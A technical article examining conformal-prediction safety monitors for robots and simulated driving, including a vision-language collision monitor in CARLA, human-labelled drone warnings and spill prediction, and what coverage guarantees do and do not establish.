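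The claim is weaker for class lists. The method replaces the usual threshold with a weighted average of five neighbouring scores. Three of the five rank below the usual threshold and one above it, so the average is usually slightly too low. A lower threshold makes the lists shorter and gives up the exact guarantee, although the paper calls it conservative. Coverage was below 90% on all five datasets, and only 88.0% on the image collection CIFAR-100. With 1,000 calibration examples, the averaging would lower coverage by only about a tenth of a percentage point, so it can't explain the whole shortfall. The lists on CIFAR-100 were 10% shorter than with the ordinary class score, but the ordinary score covered 89.6%, so some of the reduction came from lower coverage.

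The researchers also trained a network to set a robot's distance from obstacles along its path, mainly according to the width of the passage. They simulated glass that the lidar doesn't detect, hidden obstacles and errors in the robot's estimated position. The robot succeeded in 91.5% of runs with the learned distances, 87.8% with a single conformal margin everywhere and 78% with no conformal margin. With the learned distances, it also spent more of its path within 20 cm of an obstacle than it did with the single margin. A score that measures only average clearance would not reflect that being close to a wall in an open hall matters less than being close to a door frame.

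### A collision label in simulated driving

All of these scores measure errors in a description of the scene. In *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026) instead label the outcome of following a planned path. Their monitor checks planned paths in the CARLA simulator before the car drives them. A path is UNSAFE if following it for 2.5 seconds leads to a collision with a vehicle, a pedestrian or another object, and SAFE otherwise.

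The monitor works in three steps.

1. It draws the planned path on the front camera image and asks a vision-language model whether the path is safe.
2. A small classifier estimates the probability of a collision from the model's internal state just before it answers. The researchers trained this classifier on part of the calibration data and left the large model unchanged.
3. Each label has its own threshold, which depends most on past scenes that resemble the current one. Separate calibration data then correct the thresholds.

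The resulting set can contain SAFE, UNSAFE, both or neither, and the monitor raises an alarm whenever the set contains UNSAFE. With α = 0.1, at most 10% of unsafe paths should pass without an alarm. The researchers tested two models, Qwen3-VL-8B and Cosmos-Reason2-8B, on 15,321 frames from scenarios that were not in the calibration data. The false alarm rate is the share of safe paths that trigger an alarm.

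| Version | Qwen: unsafe paths flagged | Qwen: false alarms | Cosmos: unsafe paths flagged | Cosmos: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own answer | 4.6% | 0.3% | 39.1% | 1.9% |
| One threshold correction for both labels | 70.9% | 15.4% | 66.7% | 11.9% |
| A threshold per label, all scenes weighted equally | 77.5% | 27.7% | 80.5% | 30.4% |
| Full method | 89.6% | 51.8% | 88.4% | 44.5% |

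Separate corrections matter for the same reason as separate class thresholds, since safe frames outnumber unsafe ones by about five to one.

The per-label threshold in the third row flagged only about 80% of unsafe paths. If the data were exchangeable, it would have been enough to flag 90%, with or without extra weight on similar scenes, so the new scenarios probably differed too much from the calibration ones. The full method also assumes exchangeability. Its results near 90% are encouraging, but they were measured only on these scenarios and don't show that the guarantee held. Marques and colleagues acknowledge that successive frames are correlated, which also breaks exchangeability, and that the results are sensitive to how the method measures similarity.

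With Qwen, the monitor raised about 2,230 correct alarms and 6,650 false ones, so only a quarter came before a collision. Collisions were also far more common in this test than on the road. If one planned path in 10,000 were unsafe, the same rates would give about 5,800 false alarms for every correct one. Ordinary traffic might cause fewer false alarms than scenarios built to be difficult, but the rate would have to be far lower before a car could brake at every alarm. The monitor could still help choose which recordings a person should review.

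The percentages are also measured over unsafe frames rather than crashes. Suppose a camera records ten frames a second and each crash follows 25 unsafe frames. A monitor that misses the first two or three of those frames before every crash flags about 90% of unsafe frames and warns about a quarter of a second late. A monitor that misses all 25 frames before one crash in ten also flags about 90%, but it gives no warning of that crash. To tell the two monitors apart, engineers would have to count a crash as covered only if an alarm comes early enough to prevent it.

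### Human judgement, spills and the chance of safety

A person can also provide the label. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025), an annotator watched 200 simulated flights of a small drone that had to pass through a gate, and stopped 45 of them when the drone seemed unlikely to make it. The warning system compares each new camera image with images from the moments when the annotator stopped a flight and with images from safe flights.

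Its score is the distance to the most similar unsafe example minus the distance to the most similar safe one. To calibrate it, the researchers compute this score for each unsafe example against the other unsafe examples, so the same few examples serve for both comparison and calibration. With 25 unsafe flights, the lowest miss rate the method can guarantee is 1/26, or about 4%. Each unsafe flight contributes only the moment when the annotator stopped it, so the guaranteed miss rate is per flight, which is closer to what a safety engineer wants than a rate per frame.

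Human labels can include near misses and behaviour that frightens bystanders, but people disagree about these. Feldman and colleagues suggest building a separate warning region from each annotator's examples and checking whether it covers the guaranteed share of the other annotator's examples. If it does not, the system can warn whenever a case falls in either region, though this causes more false alarms.

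Some hazards are hard to see before they happen. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm tilt an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. They labeled the outcome a spill if more than five grains were visible outside the bottle. They estimated the probability of a spill for each planned movement using a latent world model, a network that predicts how a compressed description of the scene will change as the robot moves.

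Using only the camera, the model gave a probability below 20% to more than half of the movements that caused a spill. The researchers then calibrated the stopping threshold on 50 spills with α = 0.12 and tested it on 50 full and 50 empty bottles.

| Sensors | Stop if the probability reaches | Full bottles spilled | Empty bottles poured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 2% | 14% | 18% |
| Camera and touch sensor | 24% | 14% | 60% |

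Both versions spilled about as often as the target allows. The camera can't show whether the bottle is full, so calibration made the camera-only version refuse most harmless movements as well. Only adding the touch sensor reduced these refusals.

A related simulation by Kim and colleagues had a worse outcome. A vehicle had to leave a hot area before it overheated, but the camera image showed the damage only after the vehicle had left. The safety controller that learned from these images stopped the vehicle inside the hot area, where the damage never became visible.

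Another option is to predict a probability of safety instead of a label. In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) use recent camera images to estimate how likely a small car is to be on its track or in its lane a given number of frames later. They group similar predictions into bins and use conformal prediction to bound the difference between the average prediction in a bin and the share of cases that were safe. For a simulated racing car, the average bound was 0.09, and the measured error fell within the bounds 96% of the time.

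If the average prediction in a bin is 95%, then with this bound at least about 86% of its cases should be safe. The guarantee doesn't show which cases are unsafe. All the failures could be in sharp bends, where a planner that relied on the 95% figure could steer the vehicle off the track. The method is therefore better suited to estimating the overall risk of a drive than to approving a single manoeuvre.

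### What a hazard label depends on

In CARLA, a path's collision label depends partly on the 2.5-second limit, the controller that follows the path and how the simulated road users react. The simulated car also follows the path without replanning, although a real car would replan many times in 2.5 seconds.

The time limit can be too short. On a wet road where a car can brake at only 4 m/s², stopping from 30 m/s takes 112 m, a distance the car covers in 3.75 seconds at that speed. A path that hits a stationary truck after three seconds is labelled SAFE, and by the time the label changes to UNSAFE, the car can no longer stop before reaching the truck.

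A longer limit would catch this case but make prediction harder. In the racing-car test by Mao and colleagues, the most accurate predictor misclassified 18% of unsafe cases as safe when predicting 60 frames ahead, 27% at 120 frames and 36% at 180. Conformal calibration could keep the miss rate low at every horizon, but false alarms would increase instead.

Harmful examples are also rare outside simulators. The Waymo recordings that Bansal and colleagues used contained no object that posed an imminent risk. Marques and colleagues obtained thousands of unsafe frames from scenarios with walls, suddenly braking vehicles and pedestrians on the road. These scenarios are sensible choices, but we can learn little from the results about hazards they leave out, such as a cyclist who overtakes on the inside.

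An experiment by Feldman and colleagues suggests how to collect such examples. A simulated drone could hit pillars on either side of a room. When the calibration flights included collisions on only one side, the warning system missed far more than the permitted 5% once flights from the other side became common. When a quarter of the calibration collisions came from the other side, the miss rate stayed near 5% whatever the mix in the test. It may therefore matter more to include every kind of failure than to match their frequencies exactly, though this doesn't address failures nobody has thought of.

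A new planner also changes the data. Feldman and colleagues also tested a simulated drone that hit obstacles in 52% of flights. They calibrated a region of suspected unsafe states and compared several ways of using it.

| Response to the suspected unsafe region | Flights with a collision |
|---|---|
| None | 52% |
| Planner must stay out of the region | 32% |
| Planner pays a penalty for entering it | 30% |
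| Drone returns towards a known safe flight when its plan enters the region | 14% |

The region was supposed to contain 90% of the states where collisions happened, yet forbidding it removed less than half of the collisions. The drone now hit the corners of obstacles, just outside the region. This is expected, because the 90% applies to the old planner's errors. The last method kept the old planner until a warning, so the warnings stayed calibrated up to that point. After a warning, safety depended entirely on the backup manoeuvre.

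The same problem arises when a planner uses a monitor to choose among several paths. Suppose all ten paths the planner proposes are unsafe, and the monitor misses each with a probability of 10%. If the misses are independent, at least one path passes without an alarm 65% of the time, and the planner picks a path that passed. The guarantee holds for each proposed path, but not for the one the planner picks. To cover that path, engineers would have to calibrate on the paths the planner chooses while it is using the monitor.

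Even a perfect prediction of collisions would leave out some harm. A path is labeled SAFE if it passes a cyclist with 10 cm to spare or passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. If a car brakes hard and a truck hits it from behind four seconds later, the collision falls outside the time limit. A simulation that ends at the first impact has no label for what the car does next, such as pulling over with a person underneath. Brushing a traffic cone also gets the same label as hitting a pedestrian.

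Engineers could label a path unsafe if the car comes within half a metre of a person. Near misses are more common than collisions, so this label also provides more calibration data. But collisions would then need their own threshold, as rare classes do. Marques and colleagues mention failing to yield and ignoring signals as future uses of their method, and note that reliable labels for these are hard to get.

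### What a safety argument has to state

A coverage percentage becomes useful in a safety argument once engineers state the label rule, the scored error, the unit they count and how the planner uses the set. The statements for the robot among chairs and the CARLA monitor would be as follows.

| Statement | Dixit and colleagues | Marques and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Label rule | Boxes around stationary chairs that the camera can see | Collision within 2.5 seconds if a controller follows the path without replanning |
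| Scored error | Margin needed to contain the chairs | One minus the estimated probability of the recorded label |
| Unit counted | A room, seen from 2,000 sample points | A video frame with an unsafe path |
| Use of the set | The robot stays out of the enlarged boxes and out of unseen space | An alarm if the set contains UNSAFE |

The label rule should list what annotators or the simulator leave out, since nothing else in the calculation would reveal it. For the scored error, it helps to name a harmless mistake that raises the score and a dangerous one that does not. For example, the distance score for stopping stays at zero if a box is too narrow but its nearest surface is in the right place.

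A guarantee stated per room must also specify the population the rooms are drawn from. Here, "a room" means one like the simulated rooms, which have one to five chairs, so a room full of tables belongs to a different population.

The CARLA monitor is least complete in how it uses the prediction set. An alarm does not itself change the car's path, and the paper does not specify how the car should respond. Braking could also cause a collision, so if the car brakes in response to an alarm, the monitor would have to check the braking path too. An empty set means that neither label fits the scene well, but it currently raises no alarm. Treating an empty set as an alarm could increase but not reduce the share of unsafe paths that the monitor flags, at the expense of more false alarms.

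With these statements in place, engineers can convert coverage into a rate of harm. Feldman and colleagues give the simplest conversion:

P(unsafe without a warning) ≤ permitted miss rate × P(unsafe)

If 2% of flights would become unsafe and the system misses at most 10% of those, at most 0.2% of flights become unsafe without a warning. The 2% is an uncertain estimate from counting the current planner's failures. The 0.2% excludes flights that end badly after a warning, and the number of those depends on how well the backup manoeuvre works.
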